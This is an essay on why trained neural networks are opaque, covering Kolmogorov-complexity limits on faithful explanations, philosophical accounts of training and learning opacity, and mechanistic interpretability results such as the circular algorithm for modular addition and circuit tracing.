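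Langton's ant is a good test case because people can run it by hand. The ant moves around a grid of black and white squares. It turns right on a black square and left on a white one, then changes the square's colour and moves forward one square. On an all-white grid, it wanders without any obvious pattern for about 10,000 steps. It then repeats the same sequence of 104 moves forever, leaving a straight trail behind it.

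At one move a second, a person could follow all this in about three hours. She could check every move, and once the ant had begun to repeat itself on untouched squares, she could be certain that it would repeat itself forever, though nobody has proved that the ant builds a road from every starting pattern with finitely many black squares. Humphreys is right that she would then know every step and could justify the outcome. But she might have no idea why the road appears, why each section takes 104 moves to build, or what the ant would have done if one square had been black at the start. Answering the last question would take her another three hours. On Beisbart's account, she has surveyed the process but still doesn't understand it.

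So Humphreys's remark is true of the opacity he defined, but slowing a process down doesn't always remove the opacity that Beisbart defined. In the case of the ant, speed is not the main obstacle, because the observer needs either a general account of its behaviour or enough memory and computing power to work through the alternatives.

In 2011 Zwirn and Delahaye suggested that nobody could understand an irreducible process, since understanding means being able to predict the final state or at least anticipate it intuitively. Zwirn later took the milder view that understanding partly consists of simulating a process in one's head. Beings who could simulate thousands of steps almost instantly would probably not find Langton's ant surprising, but longer processes would surprise them. The later view is more plausible because it makes the difficulty depend on the observer's powers. It also means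 that this opacity is practical, even if the process is irreducible.

### The shortest program for a string

A description can be short even when the process it describes takes a long time. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million copies of "01" make a string of two million digits, but its complexity is low because a one-line program can print it. The first million digits of Rule 30's centre column also have low complexity. A program needs only the rule, the starting cell and the number of steps to print them, although it may have to run for a long time.

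The choice of programming language has only a limited effect on the length of a string's shortest description. Any program in one language can run in another with a translator, so switching languages adds at most the length of the translator, whatever the string.

Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, and counting is enough to prove it. Consider all strings of n binary digits, or bits. There are 2ⁿ of them. To shorten one by 10 bits or more, we need a program at most n − 10 bits long, and the number of such programs is

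$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{\,n-10} = 2^{\,n-9} - 1$$

Each program prints at most one string, so the proportion of strings that we can shorten by this much is less than

$$\frac{2^{\,n-9}}{2^n} = \frac{1}{512}$$

The proof doesn't identify any of the strings that can't be shortened. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that no formal theory can identify one beyond a certain length. A program can go through all the proofs in a theory such as ZF, which proves only truths about programs, looking for a proof that some particular string has a complexity above 20,000 bits. If it finds one, it prints the string and stops.

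Suppose the program is 10,000 bits long, plus 15 bits for the number 20,000. If it printed a string, that string would have a complexity of at most 10,015 bits. But the theory would have proved that the string's complexity is above 20,000 bits, which would be false. So the program never finds a proof, and the theory can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above 20,000 bits. By the counting argument, more than 99.8 per cent of strings of a million bits have a complexity above 999,990 bits. Stronger theories also have a limit, though it may be higher.

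Showing that something has a short description is much easier than showing that it has none, because the first only requires writing the description down. If years of searching fail to find a short description of a trained network, there may be none, or people may not have looked in the right place.

Chaitin's result leaves room for more modest conclusions because it covers all programs, including those that take longer to run than anyone could wait. A reasoner with unlimited finite computation could run every program of up to 1,000 bits for a trillion steps each and check whether any reproduces a network's outputs on a finite set of inputs. Whether such a program exists is arguably the more important question, since people have no use for an explanation that takes too long to work out. But people couldn't answer it this way, because there are over 10³⁰¹ programs to try.

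### What this means for explanations of AI

Two recent papers use Kolmogorov complexity to argue that explanations of AI have limits. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that an AI that performs well in a complex environment can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. They call an explanation completely faithful if a computer could use it to calculate the probability of any output as precisely as we like.

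Their proof is easier to follow without its smaller terms. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the AI gives output y for input x, let ℓ(e) be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation e, and let C(y | x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Then, roughly,

$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + \ell(e) \ge C(y \mid x)$$

This holds because the explanation fixes the probabilities, and anyone who knows them can identify an output y using a code of about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and the code together are enough to produce y, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that does so.

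Suppose a network has learned a list of 1,000 random seven-digit telephone numbers and recites it without mistakes. The list contains about 23,000 bits of information. Since the network is certain of its answer, the code takes no space, and the explanation must be about 23,000 bits long. This length doesn't make the network mysterious, because most people only want to know that it has memorised the list, which can be said without giving any of the numbers.

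The bound is also weaker than it looks, because no output is much more complex than its own length. An explanation of one page of text may have to be about as long as the compressed page, which is still short enough to read. If the output is a single word, such as "melanoma", the inequality puts almost no limit on how short the explanation can be. The bound becomes stronger if we want one explanation to cover many answers, since the answers to a million unrelated yes-or-no questions may contain a million bits. Suzuki and Wang also note that we can count the network's internal values as part of its output, which makes the bound apply to explanations of what happens inside the network. But a doctor who asks why a mole was classified as melanoma doesn't need every internal value.

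They conclude that people should give up on complete faithfulness and explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter. That is sensible advice, and most explanation methods already work this way. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show how much faithfulness people have to give up. An explanation that gets every probability right to within one part in a thousand would not be completely faithful, but it might be far shorter than one that is.

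Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the original one. He proves that if it is significantly simpler, it must differ from the original on at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition, because if the two functions always agreed, the shortest program for one would also be the shortest for the other. But a single difference may not matter. If a simple function agreed with a network on every photograph ever taken, few people would mind that it differed on some image of random dots. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to work for a limited range of inputs.

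Rao makes a stronger claim about random functions, which assign 0 or 1 to each input by the toss of a coin, but it overstates how hard they are to explain. Writing out such a function for N inputs takes N bits, and Rao claims that any explanation even slightly shorter will almost certainly be wrong about at least a quarter of the inputs. However, if we store the right output for 70 per cent of the inputs and answer 0 for the rest, about half of the remaining 30 per cent will be right by luck. Only about 15 per cent of the answers will then be wrong, although the explanation is about 30 per cent shorter. Rao's proof does work for explanations shorter than about 18 per cent of N bits, so random functions are still hard to explain.

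### Can a network that generalises be incompressible?

A trained network is not a random function. If it were, the examples it learned from would be no guide to any other input, and it would be right about new cases only half the time. A network that generalises, meaning it also does well on new cases, must have picked up some regularity, but it does not follow that the network has a short description.

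The reverse is certainly true: a short program that fits many examples will probably generalise. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits correctly classifies 100,000 examples drawn at random. A program that is wrong about more than 0.7 per cent of cases has less than one chance in 10³⁰⁵ of classifying them all correctly. There are only about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, so the chance that even one program with such a high error rate would fit every example is below 1 in 10,000.

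But a network can generalise without being compressible, because its weights may contain details that don't affect its outputs. For example, we could add a hidden unit to the exclusive-or network, fill its weights with a million random digits, and multiply its value by 0 before it reaches the output. The network would still compute exclusive-or, but nobody could shorten the list of weights by much.

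The function itself can also be hard to compress. A classifier might follow a simple rule for 99 per cent of a million inputs and get the other 10,000 wrong in no particular pattern. It would generalise very well, but an exact description would have to identify the mistakes, which takes about 81,000 bits. A short explanation could cover all the correct answers but would leave out the mistakes.

Some networks, though, have short descriptions that explain very little. If training is repeatable, anyone can reproduce a trained network exactly from its training program, data and starting weights. When the data are sums that a short program can generate, and the starting weights come from a known seed, this description may take only a few thousand bits, even for a network with a billion weights. It would be completely faithful by Suzuki and Wang's definition, since a computer could follow it to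 work out every probability, but it wouldn't explain how the network adds.

The recipe for a trained network's weights is short but takes a long time to carry out. The computer scientist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this called logical depth, which is roughly the time the shortest program for a string takes to produce it. A random string has little depth, because its shortest program just prints it. The weights could have a lot, because their shortest description might be the training process. People who want to understand the network need a description they can use without repeating the training, and Kolmogorov complexity doesn't distinguish such a description from the recipe because it ignores running time.

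Even a regularity that helps with new cases may take a long time to state. Translating new sentences from a foreign language requires knowing tens of thousands of words, and the meaning of one word usually can't be worked out from the others. An explanation of a network that had learned to translate might therefore be as long as a dictionary. But people can understand a dictionary one entry at a time, and a reasoner with a large enough memory could keep all of it in mind.

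## What is opaque about a trained neural network

Training, not a programmer, sets the weights of a large neural network, and several philosophers have concluded that this is why the network is opaque. Others blame its size, or think the hardest question is what it has learned about the world. The cause matters in practice because smaller networks would solve the problem if size alone is to blame, but even a small network might be opaque if training is to blame.

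These philosophers don't always make clear whether they mean the training algorithm or the trained network. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) holds that only the trained network is opaque, and that training is not mysterious, since students in a first course often write the training program themselves. Stein and Raidl think that training is hard to understand too. These views can both be right, because a student may know the rule for adjusting the weights without knowing what a million adjustments will do, just as someone who knows the rules of Langton's ant may not expect the road.

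### Complicated software and a network that tunes itself

Boge and Grünke compare two tools of particle physics. One is the simulation software of the ATLAS experiment, which they consider opaque because it is so complex. It combines models from several branches of physics, some based on theory and others little more than curves fitted to measurements. Physicists must choose among these models and their settings, and they cannot easily predict how the choices will interact. Many people have contributed code, and the documentation is usually sloppy.

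Still, people wrote every part of this software for a purpose. For example, two of its models can generate the same final particles, so the program could count some events twice. Physicists studied the overlap and added a procedure that rejects the duplicates, and others can find out what that procedure is for.

The other tool is a neural network that Pierre Baldi and colleagues described in 2014. They trained it on 2.6 million simulated collisions to recognise those that had produced a hypothetical heavy relative of the Higgs boson. Other collisions leave the same kinds of debris, so the network had to detect subtle differences in how the debris moved. Physicists usually give smaller networks quantities calculated from the raw measurements, such as the masses of particles that decayed before reaching the detector. Baldi's deep network did better with only the nearly raw measurements than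 networks with a single hidden layer did with both the measurements and the calculated quantities. Boge and Grünke conclude that physicists gave up some of their insight into how the physical quantities are related to achieve this success.

The network had five hidden layers of 300 units each. If every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer, a path through the hidden layers can go through any of 300 units five times over, so the number of paths is

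$$300^5 = 2.43 \times 10^{12}$$

Boge and Grünke find it hardly conceivable that a simple procedure would let a person track the flow of information along every path through the network. But nobody has to trace the paths separately, because they share connections and each unit adds up everything that reaches it. Only 360,000 multipliers (4 × 300²) link the hidden layers. At one multiplication a second, a person could use each of them once in just over four days.

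The paths matter more to someone who wants to know which ones were responsible for an output. An ordinary program takes one path each time it runs, but every path through a network may contribute to the same output. After four days of multiplication, the person would know the output but still have trouble saying what had made it high or low.

Boge and Grünke argue that training gives neural networks a second kind of opacity, in addition to the kind that comes from complexity. A scientist who builds a simulation repeatedly steps in to tune it, whereas a training algorithm adjusts a network's weights automatically, perhaps over tens of thousands of passes through the data. They argue that this makes the network opaque because nobody directed the steps or can simply look them up, and nobody can work back to them from the final weights.

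Training programs usually don't save earlier weights, but one with enough storage could save every weight after every step. Sometimes, though, no reasoner could work back to the earlier weights from the final ones. In the small exclusive-or network, suppose training adjusts only the multiplier that should be −2, and each step subtracts twice the slope of the loss. A single step then takes the multiplier to exactly −2, whatever its starting value. Even the demon couldn't tell from the −2 alone whether training had started at −1 or at 5.

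That is missing evidence about the past, though, and anyone who had written down the starting value could supply it. Boge and Grünke accept that both kinds of opacity are only practical, since the demon could repeat the training.

### Adding one property at a time

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* mentions a more systematic attempt to find what makes neural networks opaque. In 2023 Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, examined five properties that people had blamed and asked whether each is enough to cause either of two kinds of opacity. A network has opacity of inference if human experts can't say, by inspecting it, why in general it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. It has opacity of training if they can't say how, in general, its weights came from the training data.

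| Property | What it means | Enough for opacity of inference? | Enough for opacity of training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | There are very many weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Values can vary by any amount, not just between yes and no | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | The output need not change in proportion to the input | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Nobody has given the inner values a meaning | No | No |
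| Incrementality | Training uses small batches of examples, one after another | No | Yes, unless the order makes no difference |

To test whether a property makes neural networks opaque, Søgaard adds it to a small model that everyone can understand and checks whether the model becomes opaque. He rejects the opposite test, removing the property from an opaque network to see whether it becomes clear, because opacity may have several causes. The network could stay opaque because of the others, even if the removed property was one of them.

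One of his small models is a decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules. It gives 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. This is the exclusive-or function again, with "red" and "box" as the two inputs. It is nonlinear but easy to follow, so nonlinearity can't be enough for opacity. A rule that applies to people taller than six feet and older than 15 is just as clear, though it uses continuous quantities. Instrumentality isn't enough either, because a tree would stay clear if one of its rules used a compound quantity, such as volume multiplied by density.

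Size alone doesn't hide where a classifier's weights came from. A classifier may call a short film review positive because its four favourable words outweigh two unfavourable ones. If thousands of words count, each with its own weight, nobody can keep them all in mind. But in a simple statistical classifier, each weight may depend only on how often one word appears in favourable reviews, so anyone can recalculate it from the data.

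Incrementality has the opposite effect. Even a network with two weights may have adjusted them millions of times, in response to examples that arrived in a random order. If nobody recorded the order, experts can't say how the weights came about. (Some methods process examples one by one and still always end with the same model. They escape the problem.)

Søgaard argues that training history can't affect the opacity of inference. Training starts from random weights, which could, by an extraordinary coincidence, be exactly the weights that another network reached after long training. The two networks would then be identical, so they must be equally hard to understand, although only one of them has been trained.

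This counts against the view that a trained network is hard to follow because it tuned itself. But we still need to know about the training to explain why the network does well, even if we don't need it to explain a particular output. The network does well because training corrected its mistakes, whereas its twin does well by luck.

A weakness of the test is that it relies on our impressions of whether a model is clear. Søgaard's boldest suggestion, that no small model has opacity of inference, also depends on how we measure size. A few units can compute Rule 30 for one cell. If a program applies the same units to a whole row a thousand times, the number of weights stays small, but no expert could say on inspection why the centre cell is live or dead at the end. Size therefore has to include the length of the computation.

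Boge disagrees about small networks for another reason. He writes that even when people can inspect a whole network, it is not initially clear what its individual units do. This is true of the exclusive-or network, where a reader may need a minute to see that one hidden value counts the ones in the input. But this opacity doesn't count against Søgaard's suggestion, because a minute's thought removes it.

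In one sense, Søgaard doesn't think networks are opaque at all, because every step a network takes to compute an output is explicit and could be printed out. He compares a network with a doctor whose sleep apnoea patients have all had bushy eyebrows. If she diagnoses sleep apnoea in another patient with bushy eyebrows, nobody can print out her reasoning to see whether the eyebrows influenced her, and she may not know herself. By this standard, a network is easier to examine than a person doing the same job. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) similarly calls networks fully transparent in a mathematical sense, but adds that the meaning of their calculations is largely unintelligible.

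Both of Søgaard's definitions mention human experts, so neither kind of opacity necessarily affects the demon. It could handle any number of weights, and in some cases it could recover a lost training order. Twenty examples can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and a reasoner with unlimited finite computation could try them all to see which produce the final weights. If several do, the weights don't determine which order was used, as with the −2.

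### Why training is hard to foresee

Søgaard asks only how the data produced the weights. Stein and Raidl ask about training more broadly, including how quickly it converges and how well the trained network does on new cases. They treat training as a complex system, like the weather or an animal population, and identify three features that make it hard to understand.

Training is sensitive to how it starts. In many natural systems, a tiny difference at the beginning soon becomes a large one. Biologists use a simple formula to model a population from one generation to the next:

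$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$$

If x starts at 0.51, it is about 0.53 after ten generations, but if it starts at 0.52, it is about 0.996. In a neural network, according to Stein and Raidl, the exact starting weights matter less than the method of choosing them. Engineers draw the weights at random from a range or distribution, and changing one setting of that distribution can determine whether training succeeds.

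Some units have an S-shaped response, steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. The slope of tanh, a common function of this kind, is 1 when the input is 0 but only about 0.0002 when the input is 5. Gradient descent moves a weight in proportion to this slope. If the starting weights are so large that many units begin on the flat parts, the weights feeding those units hardly move.

Training also involves feedback, because the right change to one weight depends on all the others, which are changing too. Suppose training adjusts both multipliers on the hidden values in the exclusive-or network, starting from 1 and −1, when the correct multipliers are 1 and −2. The output for (1, 1) is then 2 − 1 = 1, which is too high, so the first step lowers both multipliers, to 0.5 and −1.25 if it subtracts half the slope. The output becomes 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which is too low, so the next step raises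 the second multiplier to about −1.19. This moves it away from its correct value, because the first multiplier was also lowered. Training eventually reaches −2, but less directly than it did when the first multiplier was fixed.

Training is sensitive to the examples and their order. In 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognise shapes, starting with easy ones such as squares and circles and then moving on to more varied rectangles and ellipses. How well the network did on new images depended on when they switched. In a later experiment, Koh and Liang altered one training image too slightly for people to see, and this reversed the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

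These results show that even experts often fail to foresee what training will do. Stein and Raidl concede that researchers are in a much better position than meteorologists, who can't measure the present weather exactly and don't have a perfect model of it. The people who train a network have its exact starting weights, all the data and the program that makes every adjustment.

Stein and Raidl therefore attribute the difficulty partly to feedback, which makes it hard to find useful theories of training. Researchers rely on experiments instead, and some of their findings have turned out not to be reproducible. The other two features limit what Johannes Lenhard calls pragmatic understanding, the ability to anticipate a system's general behaviour without exact calculation and to control it. Engineers often have to guess how to choose the starting weights and then proceed by trial and error.

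They conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of training, not from limits on access or cognition. They suspect that the three features are irreducible sources of opacity, since networks couldn't learn in the same way without them.

They are right about access, but the demon casts doubt on the claim about cognitive limitation. It could carry out training from every possible set of starting weights and with every order of the data. It would know which starting method works, which image to change and what the change would do, so it could control training better than any engineer. People value foresight without exact calculation because exact calculation takes them too long. The demon might never have such foresight, and so might lack pragmatic understanding in Lenhard's sense, but it would miss very little because it can calculate everything at once.

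A source of opacity can therefore be irreducible without being opaque to every reasoner. Nobody can remove the feedback from gradient descent, because the slope for one weight depends on the others. But anyone who has worked through the two steps above can see exactly what the feedback did and what would have happened if the first multiplier had stayed at 1. People can't do this with billions of weights because there are too many weights and steps to work through.

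Stein and Raidl's conclusion still suggests that improving the way researchers train networks will make them easier to understand only up to a point, after which researchers would have to replace gradient descent. It doesn't show that a better theory of training is impossible. Stein and Raidl suggest that researchers might do better to ignore individual weights and look for regularities on a larger scale, much as a population biologist can predict the number of foxes without following any particular fox.

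### What the network has learned

Someone could understand perfectly how a network is trained and still not know what it has learned. Boge argued in 2022 that how a network learns and what it learns are two dimensions of opacity, and that reducing one need not reduce the other. He thinks the adjustment of weights during training is hard to understand in much the same way as a complex simulation, but he considers the opacity of what information the network has extracted from the data to be new.

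His argument starts from a difference in how people build simulations and neural networks. A scientist who writes a simulation, such as HadCM3, begins with ideas about the thing she is simulating, while someone who trains a network begins with ideas about the data. The person training the network decides what the inputs and outputs stand for, but the network can make excellent predictions without anyone giving a meaning to the numbers in between.

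Suppose a researcher has a complete record of a network's training. It contains millions of statements about weights going up or down, and none about things in the world, such as particles or moles. To learn about the world from it, she still has to work out what the trained function represents and connect that with other scientific knowledge. The network AlphaFold2, for example, has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, while scientists have determined about 300,000 by experiment. With these predictions available, biologists still ask why proteins fold as they do.

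Conversely, people can sometimes understand a model's result without knowing how the model runs. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling showed that even a mild preference for neighbours like oneself can divide a city into separate districts. We understand this equally well whether he moved counters on a board or wrote a program.

Two studies that Boge and Grünke describe support the separation. In one, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks, with at most 12 units in a layer, to sort 4,096 patterns of points on a sphere. They measured how much information each layer carried about the input and about the correct answer. The layers gained information about the answer in a short early phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer one. This is a discovery about how networks learn, though Boge and Grünke warn that it isn't a general result about deep learning. It doesn't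 show which properties of the patterns the networks used.

Chang and colleagues did the opposite. They simulated collisions in which a new, very heavy particle decays into an electron and its antiparticle, and trained a network to distinguish these from ordinary collisions. Physicists would look at a quantity called the invariant mass, m. If the two particles have energies E₁ and E₂ and momenta **p**₁ and **p**₂, then in suitable units

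$$m^2 = (E_1 + E_2)^2 - |\mathbf{p}_1 + \mathbf{p}_2|^2$$

If each particle has an energy of 500 units and they fly off in opposite directions, their momenta cancel and m is 1,000, the mass of the new particle. If they fly in the same direction, the momenta add up and m is almost 0.

Nobody gave the network this formula. To find out whether it relied on the mass, Chang and colleagues reweighted the collisions so that every mass was equally common and no longer helped distinguish the two kinds. The network's score fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. For another version of the new particle, which also affected the angles of the debris, the score stayed above 0.6 until they also removed the information about angles.

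Boge infers that the network must have discovered these quantities for itself, which goes a little beyond the evidence. The experiment shows that the network needed the information that the mass carries, but not that any unit computes the mass. The network might use many rough clues that together provide the same information. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) makes the related point that opacity prevents us from directly judging whether hidden units in general stand for anything in the world, but doesn't show that they don't.

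The method also requires someone to guess the right quantity. Chang and colleagues knew what to test because they knew which particle they had simulated. With real data from an unknown particle, physicists might never think of the right quantity.

Boge's two dimensions, how a network works and what it has learned, are much less separate for the demon, which could calculate one from the other. The weights fix the function, so the demon can work out how the output responds to any change in the inputs. It could check whether the output depends on the mass, then do the same for every quantity that a formula of up to a thousand symbols can define. The two dimensions are separate for people because they can't carry out such a search.

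### Features that nobody has a concept for

The demon's powers may seem irrelevant if people lack a concept. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) says that networks may find patterns that nobody was looking for or knew about, and that we can't explain. Suppose a network sorts collisions by a feature that no human concept describes. An explanation of its outputs would have to mention the feature, and nobody could understand the explanation without understanding the feature. More time and a better memory would let someone do more calculations, but it isn't obvious that any amount of calculation would give them a new concept.

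This is the best argument that some of a network's opacity might affect every reasoner, and Boge and Grünke come close to making it. Their one possible exception to the demon's success was ignorance of the physics behind a pattern, which they call model-opacity. They compare it with the discovery of the Balmer series. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off. In a later notation it is

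$$\frac{1}{\lambda} = R\left(\frac{1}{2^2} - \frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

where λ is the wavelength, R is a constant and n is 3 or more. For n = 3 it gives red light of about 656 nanometres, and for n = 4 blue-green light of about 486. Balmer couldn't say why hydrogen follows this rule. An explanation had to wait for Niels Bohr's theory of the atom in 1913, which, as Boge and Grünke point out, took ingenuity and not just computing power.

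Anyone could use Balmer's formula to calculate what a different n would give, but people didn't understand hydrogen. Model-opacity is likewise ignorance of the world, and it can remain even when people understand the network itself.

People may have no concept today for the feature the network uses, as distinct from the physics behind it, but they may soon acquire one. People acquire new concepts all the time. Before the twentieth century, for example, nobody had a concept of invariant mass. It corresponds to nothing in everyday life, and a pair of very light particles can have a very large invariant mass. Yet physics students learn the concept from a formula and a few examples, and soon use it without effort.

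The reply doesn't guarantee success. A feature might depend on ten thousand conditions at once, with no pattern among them, and no person could learn to use such a feature as students use invariant mass. But this is again a problem of size, which a reasoner with a larger memory would not have.

A defender of model-opacity could answer that nobody has a method for thinking up concepts, but this doubt is much weaker for a trained network than for theories of the world. The philosopher Kyle Stanford imagined creatures that can conceive of every possible theory of some phenomenon. Boge and Grünke reply that such creatures may be impossible, as long as we know of no systematic method they could use. That is reasonable for theories of the world, which may have to mention things that nobody has ever observed. For a trained network, the demon can search for short programs that reproduce the values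 of a single unit, just as it could for the network's outputs. With a generous enough time limit it is certain to find some program, because one that runs the network would do.

Finding a program that detects a feature isn't quite the same as having a concept of it, just as a person with a Geiger counter can pick out radioactive rocks without knowing what radioactivity is. But radioactivity is a hidden property of the rocks, and a network's feature has no hidden nature of this kind. It is a function of the numbers in the input, so a reasoner who knows which inputs have the feature, how the network computes it, and how changes to the input or the weights would affect it has nothing more to discover about it. People may have to settle for knowing less, and how much less depends on how complicated the features of real networks are. Researchers have begun to study the internal parts of networks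 to find this out.

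## What taking trained networks apart has shown

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedure a trained network uses from its weights and internal values. If they succeed with a network that was opaque to them, its opacity was practical, because skill and better tools removed it. A failure shows much less, since someone else may succeed later. One of the most complete successes so far is with a small network that adds.

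### Numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, which leaves 17. Adding hours on a 12-hour clock works the same way, so five hours after ten o'clock is three.

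The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised a list. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump "grokking".

The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 70 is larger than 60. Nanda and colleagues found that training had arranged the numbers around circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a stands at the angle wₖa, where

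$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. As a increases, both go up and down like waves. The network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

On the circle with frequency 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn past the one before. Ignoring whole turns, 70 is at 76/113 of a turn and 60 is at 49/113. These add up to 125/113, or one full turn plus 12/113, and the number at 12/113 is 17. Turning by one angle and then the other therefore adds the numbers, and ignoring whole turns leaves the remainder after dividing by 113.

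The network can't add the angles directly, because it has only their cosines and sines. It uses two identities from school trigonometry instead. If α is the angle of a on one of the circles and β is the angle of b, they are:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

The attention and the hidden units compute these products approximately. The final weights then compare the sum with every possible answer c, whose angle is γ, using a third identity:

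$$\cos w_k(a+b-c) = \cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma$$

The score of c is the total of these cosines over the five frequencies, and the answer with the highest score wins.

### Why 17 gets the highest score

When c is 17, a + b − c is 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns on every circle and each cosine is 1. No other answer from 0 to 112 gives a whole number of turns, because 113 is prime. The table shows the scores of four candidates for 70 + 60 if all five waves are equally strong. (In the real network their strengths differ somewhat.)

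| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

One wave would be enough in theory, but the margin would be tiny. On the circle with frequency 14, the number 25 is right next to 17, and its cosine is 0.998. The other circles arrange the numbers differently, so an answer that is close to 17 on one is usually far from it on another. With all five waves, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, at about 2.6 each.

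This explanation passes Hills's test for understanding why. If the wave with frequency 52 is deleted, the score for 17 falls to 4, while the score for 33 rises to about 3.2 because that wave's contribution to it was negative. The right answer should still have the highest score, but by 0.8 instead of 2.4. Anyone who has followed the argument can work this out without running the network.

### Deleting waves from the network

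Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation of the network in several ways. They looked for the waves in the weights and found that the numbers' codes have appreciable strength at only six frequencies, five of which matter later in the network. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the unit's variation.

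The interventions are better evidence, because they show what the network depends on. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those 433 units with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3 per cent and the accuracy stayed the same. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, as the calculation above would suggest. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent, so the other components were slightly harmful. When they removed from the hidden values the ten directions that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

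Some details remain unexplained, including what the other 79 hidden units do. But people now know why this network gives 17, and they understand it well enough to reason about altered versions. The work didn't make the network's answers easier to predict or check, since anyone who can add could already do both for all 12,769 of them.

Nanda and colleagues also explained the sudden jump during training by measuring how well the network did at each stage with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the pairs and didn't use the waves. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the circular method, though its answers to new pairs were still poor. Over the next 4,600 passes, the memorised material disappeared, because training constantly shrinks weights the network doesn't need, and accuracy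 on new pairs rose sharply. So at least one of the surprises that Stein and Raidl would count as learning opacity now has an explanation. But the explanation came afterwards, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

### The same sums by other methods

Other networks learn to do the same sums differently. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues distinguished the method above, which they called the Clock, from another they called the Pizza. A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle. The midpoint also reveals the sum, but it lies near the centre and carries little information if the two numbers are almost opposite each other. A Pizza network's scores therefore depend on the difference between the numbers as well as on their sum. Which method a network learns depends on how engineers design and train it.

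*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews further differences. One-layer transformers use between three and eight frequencies, while simple feedforward networks use all of them, which would be 56 for sums modulo 113. The paper argues that the different networks all implement a single abstract algorithm. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had already examined whether networks learn a wider family of operations, such as combining two shuffles of a few objects, in the same way.

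*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also finds periodic features in a very different kind of network, an image generator that produces a picture of the answer. The generator combines these features by the same trigonometric identities. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) applies this discovery by building the circle into a network's design, which should let the network skip the long period of memorising.

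An explanation of one trained network may therefore be wrong for another, even if both give the same answers. To learn why a network adds correctly, researchers have to examine that network, although they now know what to look for.

### Tracing one prompt through a language model

Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits (groups of connected units that do a particular job) for much harder tasks. A single hidden unit in a language model may also respond to several unrelated things, so listing what each unit does wouldn't help much.

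In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried to get round this by training a second network to imitate the hidden layers of the original, a method they describe in *Circuit Tracing*. The second network has many more units, called features, but only a few are active at once, which makes it easier to say what each one responds to. For a given prompt, the researchers then draw a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the output. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". According to *J-Space* (2026), the same research programme traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, chose rhymes in advance and handled several languages.

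The substitute is only a rough copy of the original model. The largest substitute predicts the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts, according to an online summary, Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*. For an individual prompt, the researchers correct the difference by adding error terms to the graph, but nobody knows what these terms mean. They also take the attention patterns as given, so a graph shows what the model did with the information it combined but not why it combined those pieces. According to iblai (2025), a podcast, the researchers acknowledge both gaps in their paper.

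Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs partially reveal the steps a model took. The researchers estimated at the time that they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Where the method works, it helps people understand why the model produced a particular output, and they can test that explanation by changing a feature and seeing whether the output changes as the graph implies. Unlike the five waves for modular addition, the graphs don't give a general account of the model.

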